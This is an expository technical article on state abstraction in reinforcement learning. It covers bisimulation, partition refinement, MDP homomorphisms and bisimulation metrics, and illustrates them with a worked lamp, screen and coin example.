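# State abstraction in reinforcement learning: merging states by reward and dynamics, and when observation statistics give the same result

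## States, rewards and what it means to merge two states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. At each moment the agent's environment is in some state, and most environments have far too many states to learn about one by one. State abstraction treats different states as one, so that whatever the agent learns in one of them applies to the others. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated self-driving car. The positions of other vehicles and the traffic lights matter to the driving, but the color of the buildings doesn't, so two moments that differ only in the color of a building can be treated as the same state.

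Deciding which states to merge is harder in general. One family of rules is based on the decision problem. Some of these rules merge two states if they have the same rewards and lead to the same places, and others if each action has the same value in both. Another family uses only the statistics of what the agent observes, with no reward and sometimes no record of the agent's actions. These rules are attractive because video is more plentiful than recordings that also list every action and reward. The two families sometimes merge exactly the same states. Explaining when this happens requires exact definitions and an example small enough to work out by hand.

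### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this is less restrictive than it seems, because including the last few steps in the state is usually enough to make a non-Markov environment Markov. In general, the reward may also depend on the action and the next state, but a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the current state is enough here.

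A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability with which the agent takes each action. The value of a policy in state $s$ is the expected sum of all rewards from $s$ onward, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. If $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2. $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from $s$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation connects them:

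$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

An agent that has $Q^*$ needs nothing else to act optimally. It picks the action with the highest number.

### A lamp, a screen and a coin

The state in the example has three parts with two values each, which makes eight states. A lamp $x$ is on or off. A screen $e$ shows 0 or 1 and switches with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does. A coin $c$ is tossed again at each step and lands heads or tails with equal probability. The agent sees all three parts and has two actions. "Leave" does nothing, and "flip" switches the lamp. The discount factor is 0.5.

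Two tasks share this environment. Task A gives a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is on. Task B gives a reward of 1 whenever the lamp and the screen match, with "on" counting as 1 and "off" as 0. In both tasks the reward depends on the current state, so an action can only change later rewards.

For task A the optimal values are immediate. With the lamp on, the agent leaves it alone and collects 1 forever, which is worth 2. With the lamp off, it collects nothing now, flips, and is then in a state worth 2, which after discounting gives 1. In task B the agent should leave a lamp that matches the screen and flip one that doesn't. Either way the two will match at the next step with probability 0.9, so the future is equally good from both situations and a match is worth exactly 1 more than a mismatch. If $V$ is the value of a match, then $V = 1 + 0.5\,(V - 0.1)$, which gives 1.9 for a match and 0.9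 for a mismatch. The full set of optimal action values is:

| Task and situation | $Q^*$ of "leave" | $Q^*$ of "flip" |
|---|---|---|
| A, lamp on | 2 | 1.5 |
| A, lamp off | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, lamp and screen match | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| B, lamp and screen differ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The coin doesn't affect any of these numbers, and in task A the screen doesn't either, but they are different kinds of noise. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish noise that occurs at each step independently of the history from exogenous noise, which evolves over time but independently of the agent's actions. Their example of exogenous noise is a flock of geese moving behind an agent that is trying to walk along the pavement. A goose's current position is a good guide to its next one, and the agent's steps don't change that. The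 coin is independent noise and the screen is exogenous noise. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), which introduced a formal model of such environments, also requires that the exogenous part have no effect on the part the agent can manipulate. The screen meets this condition, since only the agent switches the lamp.

In the version of the model that Misra and colleagues use, the reward depends only on the agent's own part of the state and its action, so exogenous noise never matters to the task. Task A fits this model. The agent can't control the screen in task B either, but whether the lamp brings any reward depends on what the screen shows, so the usual term "noise" is misleading. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) allows for features that are uncontrollable but still relevant to control, and the screen in task B is such a feature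 because the reward depends on it.

### Partitions and encoders

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi$ from states to abstract states. Researchers who train neural networks call such a function an encoder. As Abel describes it, each state passes through $\phi$, and the agent learns and acts on the output alone. States that share an output form a cell, and the cells partition the state set. For example, the encoder that outputs only the lamp's value divides the eight states into two cells of four. Even eight states can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, from a single cell of all eight to eight cells of one state each.

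An agent that works from $\phi(s)$ has to behave the same way in every state of a cell. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that an abstraction that makes more distinctions leaves more policies available. With two actions and eight states there are 256 deterministic policies, and only four of them depend on the lamp alone. The best policy for task A is among those four, but the best policy for task B is not. Suppose the screen starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the lamp. In task B, any policy that depends only on the lamp then produces a match half the time, which is worth 1 on average, whereas the optimal policy averages 1.4.

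Merging states can also break the Markov property. Vereecken and colleagues show this with a deterministic example that has five states. From the first state, one action leads to state 2a and another to state 2b. State 2a then leads to state 3 and state 2b to state 4, with different rewards. If 2a and 2b are merged, what follows the merged state depends on the agent's previous action, which the merged state doesn't record. No transition probabilities defined over the abstract states can describe this process accurately. Averaging over the merged states gives an approximate MDP, but the result depends on how they are weighted.

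To compare abstractions one needs an order. An abstraction $\phi_1$ is finer than $\phi_2$, and $\phi_2$ is coarser than $\phi_1$, if $\phi_1$ keeps every distinction that $\phi_2$ keeps:

$$\phi_1(s) = \phi_1(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_2(s) = \phi_2(t) \quad \text{for all states } s, t.$$

By this definition, every abstraction is finer than itself. The encoder that reports both lamp and screen is finer than both the lamp encoder, which reports only the lamp, and the "match" encoder, which reports only whether lamp and screen agree. The lamp and match encoders are not comparable, because the lamp encoder merges "on, 0" with "on, 1", which the match encoder keeps apart, and the match encoder merges "on, 1" with "off, 0", which the lamp encoder keeps apart. Both have two cells, so counting cells would not distinguish them.

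### Sufficient, minimal, and the same

An abstraction is sufficient for a purpose if it keeps every distinction the purpose needs, and minimal if it also keeps no others. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) makes these definitions precise for any finite list of tasks, where a task is a function that assigns an answer to each input. Merging two inputs whenever every task on the list assigns them the same answer produces a sufficient partition. Every other sufficient partition is finer, so this one is the coarsest.

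When the job is to state the current reward, the coarsest sufficient partition is the lamp encoder's for task A and the match encoder's for task B. A list containing both tasks needs four cells, one for each combination of lamp and screen. Meng and colleagues prove that adding tasks to a list never makes the coarsest sufficient partition strictly coarser. They also show that if an encoder merges two inputs into one code and some task has different answers for them, no later processing of the code can get that task right on data that contain both.

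Their tasks involve no actions and no passage of time. Acting well can require knowing more than the current reward, because two states with equal rewards now may lead to different rewards later. Rules for state abstraction differ largely in what they use instead of the list: all rewards and transitions, the optimal action values, or future observations.

Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, because the partition that merges no states is sufficient for every purpose. Echchahed and Castro note that a representation with too much information can slow learning and hinder convergence to the optimal policy, while one with too little makes that convergence impossible.

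Two abstractions coincide when they partition the states in the same way, whatever the cells are called. An encoder that outputs "on" and "off" coincides with one that outputs 7 and 3 if both split the states in the same way. Vereecken and colleagues call such abstractions isomorphic. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) therefore aims to recover the true encoder only "up to label permutation".

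Showing that one abstraction suffices for another's purpose is weaker than showing that the two coincide. If $\phi_2$ is the coarsest abstraction that serves some purpose, any finer abstraction $\phi_1$ also retains everything needed for it. For example, the encoder that reports lamp and screen is enough for task A, since one can read off the lamp, but it does not coincide with the lamp encoder. Two abstractions coincide only if each is finer than the other. So to show that a method finds the same states, one must prove both that it keeps enough for control and that it keeps nothing more.

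### Information in bits

Researchers who start from observations usually state their rules in terms of information, which has its own unit. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. We write $H(p)$ for the entropy of a quantity that takes two values with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. For example, $H(0.1) = 0.469$, so an event with a 10% chance leaves less than half as much uncertainty as a fair coin. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is zero when the two are independent.

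In the long run the screen shows 0 and 1 equally often, so without knowing its present value, the next value has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the present value is known, the only uncertainty is whether the screen will switch, which has an entropy of $H(0.1) = 0.469$ bits. The present value therefore carries $1 - H(0.1) = 0.531$ bits about the next one. The same calculation gives 0 bits for the coin, so it distinguishes independent noise from noise that is only exogenous. From one step to the next the screen behaves like a binary symmetric channel with $f = 0.1$, which MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces as a noisy disk drive that transmits each bit correctly with probability $1-f$ and wrongly with probability $f$.

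*Observations Meet Actions* (2025) treats an encoder's output $Z$ as sufficient for a hidden context $C$ when $I(C;Z) = I(C;O)$, where $O$ is the observations. The encoding then keeps all the information that the observations hold about the context.

The 0.531 bits are calculated without using the reward, so the figure is the same in task A, where the agent can ignore the screen without losing value, and in task B, where ignoring it lowers the average value from 1.4 to 1. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), on models that predict how a graphical interface responds to actions, merges two histories when they end in the same observation and give the same probabilities for the next observation under every action. Any rule that uses only observations and actions, as this one does, gives the same partition of the lamp, screen and coin whatever the task. The minimal partition needed to state the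 reward differs between tasks A and B, so the rule's partition can match at most one of them. Under what conditions does the partition based on observations match the one based on the task?

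## Merging states with the same rewards and transitions

A cautious way to make an abstraction sufficient for acting well is to merge two states only if they give the same immediate reward and, for every action, lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. This definition is circular because it uses equivalence between later states to define equivalence between the current ones.

### From lumpable chains to stochastic bisimulation

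John Kemeny and Laurie Snell dealt with this circularity in 1960 for Markov chains, which have transition probabilities but no actions or rewards. They tested a whole partition at once instead of comparing states in pairs. A chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if all states in the same block have the same probability of moving into any given block. The sequence of blocks is then also a Markov chain.

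Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, credit Kim Larsen and Arne Skou with the next step, adapting lumpability to chains whose states carry labels. The result is probabilistic bisimilarity, which verification programs such as PRISM and Storm can compute to shrink a model. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to MDPs, where the condition must hold for every action and merged states must also have the same rewards. According to Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of equivalence for MDPs in 2003 and found stochastic bisimulation the most appropriate.

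An equivalence relation on the states is a stochastic bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ that it relates satisfy, for every action $a$ and every equivalence class $C$,

$$R(s) = R(t) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid t,a), \qquad \text{where } P(C \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Two states are bisimilar if some stochastic bisimulation relates them.

Bisimilarity requires more than equal reward statistics. Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin and is rewarded for a correct bet. The coin lands in full view before the bet if the agent starts in state $q$, but after the bet if it starts in state $r$. If the agent fixes its actions in advance, each reward sequence has the same probability from $q$ as from $r$. If it instead bets on the side it sees, it always wins from $q$, but from $r$ it sees nothing before betting and wins only half the time. The two states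 are not bisimilar, because $q$ leads to "heads showing" or "tails showing" before the bet and $r$ does not. For chains without actions, bisimilarity is finer than the relation Fatmi and colleagues call language equivalence, which compares only the probabilities of label sequences.

An MDP usually has many bisimulations, always including the relation that merges no states. When the set of states is finite, one of them is the coarsest. To combine any two bisimulations, link every pair of states that either one relates, then merge all states connected by a chain of links. Each class of the combined relation is a union of classes of each original relation. Two directly linked states have the same reward and the same probability of entering each class of the bisimulation that relates them. By addition, they also have the same probability of entering each combined class. These equalities hold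 along the whole chain, so the combined relation is a bisimulation, and it is at least as coarse as both originals. Combining all the bisimulations gives the coarsest one, which relates exactly the bisimilar states.

### Why the merged problem has the right solution

The classes of a bisimulation form a smaller MDP. Its reward $\bar R(C)$ and transition probabilities $\bar P(C' \mid C,a)$ are those of any state in $C$, and by definition it doesn't matter which. Let $\bar V$ be the optimal value function of this merged MDP, and give each original state $s$ the value of its class $[s]$. Then

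$$\max_a \Big[ R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \bar V([s']) \Big] = \max_a \Big[ \bar R([s]) + \gamma \sum_{C} \bar P(C \mid [s],a)\, \bar V(C) \Big] = \bar V([s]).$$

The first equality groups the next states by class, and the second is the Bellman equation of the merged MDP. So these values also satisfy the Bellman equation of the original MDP. That equation has only one solution, because if the largest difference between two solutions were $D$, the equation would make that difference at most $\gamma D$, so $D$ must be zero. Therefore $V^*(s) = \bar V([s])$. The same calculation for a single action gives $Q^*(s,a) = \bar Q([s],a)$, where $\bar Q$ is the optimal action value in the merged MDP. An action that is best for a class is therefore best in every state of the class, so an optimal policy of the merged MDP is also optimal in the original.

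The guarantee also holds for an agent that doesn't know the probabilities. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, still converges to an optimal policy when it is given only the merged states.

### Partition refinement

The definition tests a partition but doesn't produce one. Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the coarsest by starting with too few blocks and splitting them:

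1. Put all states with the same reward into one block.
2. Choose a block $C$, a target block $B$ and an action $a$. For each state in $C$, compute the probability that $a$ leads into $B$.
3. If all these probabilities are equal, $C$ is stable with respect to $B$ and $a$. If not, split $C$ into groups with equal probabilities.
4. Repeat until every block is stable with respect to every block and action.

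No split separates bisimilar states. As long as bisimilar states are together, every block $B$ is a union of bisimilarity classes, so two bisimilar states have the same probability of entering $B$ and stay in the same block. When the splitting stops, the partition is a bisimulation, and it is the coarsest one because it never separates bisimilar states.

Every split adds at least one block, so there can't be more splits than final blocks. Dean and Givan show that the number of stability checks grows at most with the square of the number of final blocks. For an MDP written out as a table, Ferns and colleagues give a total running time of order $|A|\,|S|^3$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states.

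That takes little computation for eight states, but it becomes impractical when many variables describe the state, since 30 two-valued variables give about a billion states. Dean and Givan therefore also run the algorithm on logical descriptions of blocks, such as "lamp on and screen 0", without listing the states. In that form, finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from keeping the descriptions as short as possible. An algorithm that never simplifies them can run in time polynomial in the size of its output, but the output may be much longer than necessary.

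### The two tasks

In task A, grouping states by reward gives two blocks of four states each, lamp on and lamp off. In every state, "leave" keeps the lamp as it is and "flip" switches it, both with probability 1. The screen and the coin don't affect these probabilities, so both blocks are stable. The algorithm stops without splitting either block, and the final classes are lamp on and lamp off.

Task B also begins with two blocks, match and mismatch. Each contains states with the lamp on and states with the lamp off, and it isn't obvious that they behave alike. Since the screen keeps its value with probability 0.9, the probabilities are as follows:

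| Lamp and screen now | Block | Chance of a match after "leave" | Chance of a match after "flip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, 1 | match | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| off, 0 | match | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| on, 0 | mismatch | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| off, 1 | mismatch | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first two rows are identical, and so are the last two. Since there are only two blocks, the chance of a mismatch is one minus the chance of a match, so both blocks are stable under both actions. Task B therefore has two classes, and neither the lamp alone nor the screen alone determines which class a state belongs to.

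The merged MDP reproduces the values for all eight states. For example, flipping from a match is worth $1 + 0.5\,(0.1 \times 1.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9) = 1.5$, as in the original.

A method that only drops variables would miss this partition. Dean and Givan consider such methods because they need much less computation, and prove that there is always a coarsest bisimulation among the partitions these methods can produce. In task B, we get that partition by dropping the coin and keeping both lamp and screen, which makes four classes instead of two. It is sufficient, and a policy computed from it is optimal, but it isn't minimal.

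The two classes in task B also depend on the screen being as likely to switch from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0. If it switched from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 but from 1 to 0 with probability 0.2, leaving the lamp alone would preserve the match in "off, 0" with probability 0.9 and in "on, 1" with probability 0.8. The match block would split, and the mismatch block would split for the same reason, so task B would have four classes while task A would still have two.

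### Bisimulation as a map

Li, Walsh and Littman stated the condition in 2006 for an encoder $\phi$ rather than for a relation. The encoder is a model-irrelevance abstraction if $\phi(s) = \phi(t)$ implies that $R(s) = R(t)$ and that, for every action $a$ and abstract state $z$,

$$\sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = z} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = z} P(s' \mid t,a).$$

This is the definition of a stochastic bisimulation whose classes are the cells of $\phi$. The lamp encoder is a model-irrelevance abstraction for task A, and the match encoder is one for task B. The encoder that outputs both lamp and screen is one for both tasks.

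A partition can be finer than the coarsest bisimulation, so that each cell contains only bisimilar states, and still not be a bisimulation. For example, an encoder for task A might report the lamp and, only when the lamp is off, the screen as well. It has three cells, "on", "off, 0" and "off, 1", and the states in each cell are bisimilar because they agree on the lamp. But flipping from "on" leads to "off, 0" with probability 0.9 if the screen now shows 0 and 0.1 if it shows 1, and the "on" cell doesn't include the screen. The transitions therefore can't be written in terms of these three cells, which shows that adding a distinction to a good abstraction can break it.

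Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, restate this using coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes a system by what each state does in one step. For an MDP, one step consists of an output, such as the reward, and a distribution over next states for each action. An encoder is a homomorphism if there is an abstract system for which encoding a state and then taking a step in the abstract system gives the same distribution over abstract states as taking a step in the original system and then encoding the result.

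Li, Walsh and Littman's definition compares merged states only with one another and doesn't include an abstract system. Zhang and colleagues prove that the maps satisfying this definition are exactly the homomorphisms, because an abstract system exists whenever the merged states' rewards and transitions match. They also prove that merging the states within each class of an equivalence relation gives a homomorphism if and only if the relation is a bisimulation. An encoder that learns to predict its own next output and the reward can therefore find a bisimulation without computing distances between states.

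The advantage of their formulation is that it covers many properties at once. Their results show what carries over between the original and the merged system for safety conditions, value functions, bisimulation relations and distances, provided that the property obeys a rule relating each state to its possible successors. For example, suppose the agent in task A always chooses "leave". The four states with the lamp off then satisfy the condition "no reward now or later", because each has zero reward and leads only to others of the four. By one of their theorems, a property that obeys its rule in the original system yields one that obeys the same rule in the merged system, so the abstract state "off" satisfies the condition too.

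Another theorem concerns properties proposed directly for the abstract states. If such a property obeys its rule when translated back to the original states, it also obeys the rule in the merged system. The theorem requires every abstract state to correspond to at least one original state. Otherwise, the merged system could contain extra states whose behavior can't be checked in the original system.

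Zhang and colleagues do not specify what a state outputs, and this choice matters for the comparison with rules based on observations. Tasks A and B each have two classes if the output is the reward, and eight if it is everything the agent sees, because no two states look the same. Zhang and colleagues also show that a homomorphism preserves the probabilities of the next observation under each action, but that an encoder can predict the next observation correctly without being a homomorphism.

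### When the actions need new names

Some states are equivalent in a task only if their actions are also swapped. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that moves north, south, east or west on a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. Moving east from one cell has the same effect as moving north from its mirror image, since both bring the agent a step closer to the goal. Bisimulation compares east with east, so it doesn't merge the two cells, and Dean and Givan's method can't reduce this grid at all.

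Ravindran and Barto's solution is the MDP homomorphism. It consists of a map $f$ from states to abstract states and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from the actions available there to abstract actions. The reward and the transition probabilities must agree after translation:

$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad P'(z \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = z} P(s' \mid s,a).$$

If every $g_s$ leaves actions unchanged, this reduces to a model-irrelevance abstraction. Ravindran and Barto prove by induction on the number of remaining steps that $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the optimal value of $g_s(a)$ in $f(s)$. An optimal policy for the smaller MDP therefore translates into an optimal policy for the original. If $g_s$ maps several actions to the same abstract action, the agent can divide the abstract action's probability equally among them.

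Renaming the actions doesn't allow any more merging in tasks A and B, because the two classes in each task already differ in reward. Suppose instead that task B rewards the agent for the state it arrives in, not the one it is in. The expected reward of an action is then its probability of producing a match, which is 0.9 for "leave" in a match or "flip" in a mismatch, and 0.1 otherwise. Bisimulation still needs two classes, because "leave" has a different expected reward in each. An MDP homomorphism needs only one state, with the actions "aim for a match" and "aim for a mismatch". Always aiming for a match is worth $0.9 / (1 - 0.5) = 1.8$, which is the optimal value from all eight original states.

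The agent still has to know whether the lamp and screen match, because that determines whether it should leave the lamp or flip it when aiming for a match. This distinction is now in the translation of the actions instead of the state map. An agent that acts only on an encoder's output can't reduce the state space this way. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat MDP homomorphisms separately, as a change to the interface between agent and environment. Finding the smallest homomorphic image can also take too much computation to be practical, and Ravindran and Barto note that one often has to settle for a reasonably small MDP.

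### A switch that fails one time in a hundred

The most serious practical objection to bisimulation is that it requires probabilities to be exactly equal, although they usually come from measurements. Suppose "flip" fails with probability 0.01 when the coin shows heads and always works when it shows tails. In task A, refinement begins with the same two blocks as before, but they are no longer stable. A flip leaves the lamp on with probability 0.01 from "on, heads" and 0 from "on, tails", and turns it on with probability 0.99 from "off, heads" and 1 from "off, tails". The algorithm therefore splits both blocks by the coin. The next toss is still fair and the screen still doesn't affect the lamp, so the four new blocks are stable and the algorithm stops.

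Task A now has four classes instead of two, although the decision problem has hardly changed. The best policy is the same as before, so the lamp encoder still supports it. The optimal value of "off, heads" falls from 1 to about 0.995, and no other optimal action value changes by more than that. A failure rate of one in a billion would produce the same four classes. A failure rate of 0.01 for both heads and tails would leave the original two intact, because the classes depend on whether the merged states differ, not on how reliable the switch is.

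Ferns and colleagues make the objection with a four-state MDP that has a single action. Only one state, $v$, can have a nonzero reward. Two of the others, $s$ and $t$, move to $v$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If the reward of $v$ is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, however small, $v$ forms its own equivalence class, and $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar only if $p$ and $q$ are exactly equal. So $s$ and $t$ can fail to be bisimilar even when the reward is tiny and the probabilities are so close that merging the two states would do almost no harm.

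Some merges remain valid when the transition probabilities change. Fatmi and colleagues examine which pairs of states in a labelled chain stay bisimilar under every change to the probabilities that adds no new transitions. They prove that two different states do so only if they have the same label and every possible successor of one is equivalent, in the same robust sense, to every possible successor of the other. They also prove that a pair that stays bisimilar under all sufficiently small changes of this kind stays bisimilar under all of them. Their chains have no actions, but one can apply the condition to "leave" and "flip" separately, with the reward as the label. Task A's classes meet the condition because, when the lamp is on, every successor under "leave" has it on and every successor under "flip" has it off. Biasing the coin or speeding up the screen therefore doesn't affect them.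 Task B's classes fail the condition because a match can lead to either a match or a mismatch. The unequal switching rates for the screen, discussed earlier, are one change that breaks them.

The faulty switch breaks even task A's sturdy classes because it adds a transition that didn't exist before, from "on" to "on" under "flip". *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a condition that also allows added transitions. Under this condition, the states may no longer be exactly bisimilar, but a numerical distance between them stays small. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi and Kiefer, 2026) proved that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the distance to stay small.

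One remedy is to tolerate small differences. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, group states into blocks within which transition probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and describe the merged system by ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, task A again reduces to two classes. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives a smaller model and a less accurate solution.

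But partition refinement relies on an equivalence relation, and being equal within a tolerance isn't one. Suppose the failure rate depended on a three-sided die instead of the coin and took the values 0, 0.01 and 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.01, the middle case could join either of the others, but those two couldn't join each other, so there may be no single coarsest partition. The computation also becomes harder. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard even when the original is written out in full as a table, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent. Ferns and colleagues instead replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that varies smoothly with the rewards and probabilities.

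## Measuring how close two states are to equivalent

Ferns and colleagues wanted a smooth distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. Without the smoothness requirement, they could have assigned distance 0 to every bisimilar pair and 1 to every other pair, but that distance would give no more information than the bisimulation partition.

Rewards are easy to compare by taking their absolute difference. Transition probabilities are harder to compare, because how much a difference in next states matters depends on how far those next states are from being equivalent. A distance between states therefore requires a distance between next-state distributions, which in turn depends on the distance between states.

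### The transport problem

The Kantorovich distance, which many researchers call the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, comes from the theory of transport. Suppose each state $x$ supplies an amount $P(x)$ of some good and each state $y$ needs an amount $Q(y)$, where both sets of amounts add up to 1. Shipping one unit from $x$ to $y$ costs $d(x,y)$. A transport plan $\lambda$ specifies an amount $\lambda(x,y)$ for every route, so that each state ships out exactly what it supplies and receives exactly what it needs. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

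$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_{\lambda} \sum_{x,y} \lambda(x,y)\, d(x,y).$$

A plan is also a joint distribution of two random states, one distributed as $P$ and the other as $Q$. Mathematicians call it a coupling.

In task B, for example, taking "leave" from a match leads to another match with probability 0.9 and to a mismatch with probability 0.1. From a mismatch, these probabilities are reversed. Let $D$ be the distance between a match and a mismatch, and let states of the same kind be at distance zero. The optimal transport plan moves 0.8 of the probability from matches to mismatches and leaves the rest in place, so the distance between the two distributions is $0.8D$.

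The proof of the value bound below needs one property of this distance. Let $u$ be any function on the states with $u(x) - u(y) \le d(x,y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. Then for every plan $\lambda$,

$$\sum_x P(x)u(x) - \sum_y Q(y)u(y) = \sum_{x,y} \lambda(x,y)\,[u(x)-u(y)] \le \sum_{x,y} \lambda(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

This holds for the cheapest plan too, so the averages of $u$ under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $W_d(P,Q)$.

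### A distance that reproduces itself

Ferns and colleagues combine the two comparisons in an operator $F$ that turns one distance into another:

$$F(d)(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(s) - R(t)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big].$$

The bisimulation metric is the distance that $F$ leaves unchanged. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this form. Ferns and colleagues also weight the two terms, but if the weight on the transport term is $\gamma$, the other weight only rescales every distance.

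There is exactly one such distance. If $d$ and $d'$ differ by at most $\delta$ on every pair of states, then any transport plan's cost under $d$ is within $\delta$ of its cost under $d'$, because the plan moves one unit in total. The same is true of the minimum cost, so $F(d)$ and $F(d')$ differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. This makes $F$ a contraction, so there is only one solution, as with the Bellman equation. The metric can be computed by starting with $d_0 = 0$ for every pair and applying $F$ repeatedly. Each round changes the distances by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the round before, so they converge. Ferns and colleagues first proved that a smallest solution exists, and their 2005 sequel, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, used the contraction argument to prove that it is the only one.

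Bisimilar states are at distance zero because they are at distance zero in every round. Two bisimilar states have equal rewards and the same probability of entering each bisimulation class, so a plan can move probability only within classes. If bisimilar states are at distance zero under $d_n$, these moves cover no distance, and $d_{n+1}$ is also zero for the pair.

For the converse, suppose $d(s,t) = 0$ under the final metric. Then $R(s) = R(t)$, and for every action some plan turns the next-state distribution of $s$ into that of $t$ by moving probability only between states at distance zero. By the triangle inequality, states at distance zero from each other form classes. The plan moves no probability between classes, so both distributions give each class the same probability. Being at distance zero is therefore a bisimulation, and $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar.

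### Distances bound differences in value

The metric is useful for control because no two states can differ more in optimal value than in distance:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t).$$

The proof runs value iteration alongside the computation of the metric. Let $V_0 = 0$, and let $V_{n+1}(s)$ be the largest value over actions of $R(s) + \gamma \sum_u P(u \mid s,a)V_n(u)$. These functions converge to $V^*$. The claim is that $|V_n(s) - V_n(t)| \le d_n(s,t)$ in every round. It holds at the start, where both sides are zero. If it holds for $n$, then

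$$|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(t)| \le \max_a \Big[ |R(s)-R(t)| + \gamma\,\Big|\sum_u \big(P(u \mid s,a) - P(u \mid t,a)\big)V_n(u)\Big| \Big] \le d_{n+1}(s,t).$$

The first inequality holds because two maxima over the same actions can't differ by more than the largest difference for a single action. The second follows from the transport property above with $u = V_n$, which meets the condition by the induction hypothesis. Letting $n \to \infty$ gives the bound.

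In task A, the screen and the coin affect neither the reward nor the lamp, so two states with the same lamp value are at distance zero. If the lamp is on in one state and off in the other, the rewards differ by 1, and the lamps still differ after the agent takes the same action in both. The distance therefore satisfies $D = 1 + 0.5D$, so $D = 2$, and the successive rounds produce 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. The optimal values, 2 and 1, differ by only 1. In task B the equation is $D = 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8D$, so a match and a mismatch are about 1.67 apart, and their optimal values again differ by 1. The bound holds in both tasks but is not tight.

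### The faulty switch again

Now suppose "flip" fails with probability 0.01 on heads, the fault that split both of task A's classes by the coin. Any state with the lamp on is still at distance 2 from any state with it off, because "leave" works as before. The states "on, heads" and "on, tails" have equal rewards, and "leave" has the same effect in both, so only "flip" can separate them. It leaves the lamp on with probability 0.01 from heads and 0 from tails. The best transport plan therefore moves 0.01 of probability across a distance of 2, which gives 0.02, and discounting halves this to 0.01. The two "off" states are 0.01 apart for the same reason. In general, a failure rate of $p$ puts two states that differ only in the coin at distance $p$.

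These distances can be used to compare abstractions that group states differently. The lamp encoder and the exact partition now treat the coin differently, but in task A this affects states only 0.01 apart, whereas an encoder that left out the lamp would merge states at distance 2.

To merge nearby states, Ferns and colleagues choose some seed states and put every state within $\varepsilon$ of a seed into its cluster, with each state in only one cluster. They give each cluster the average rewards and transitions of its members. With the metric in the form used here, the optimal value of a cluster $C$ in the merged MDP satisfies

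$$|V^*(C) - V^*(s)| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in } C.$$

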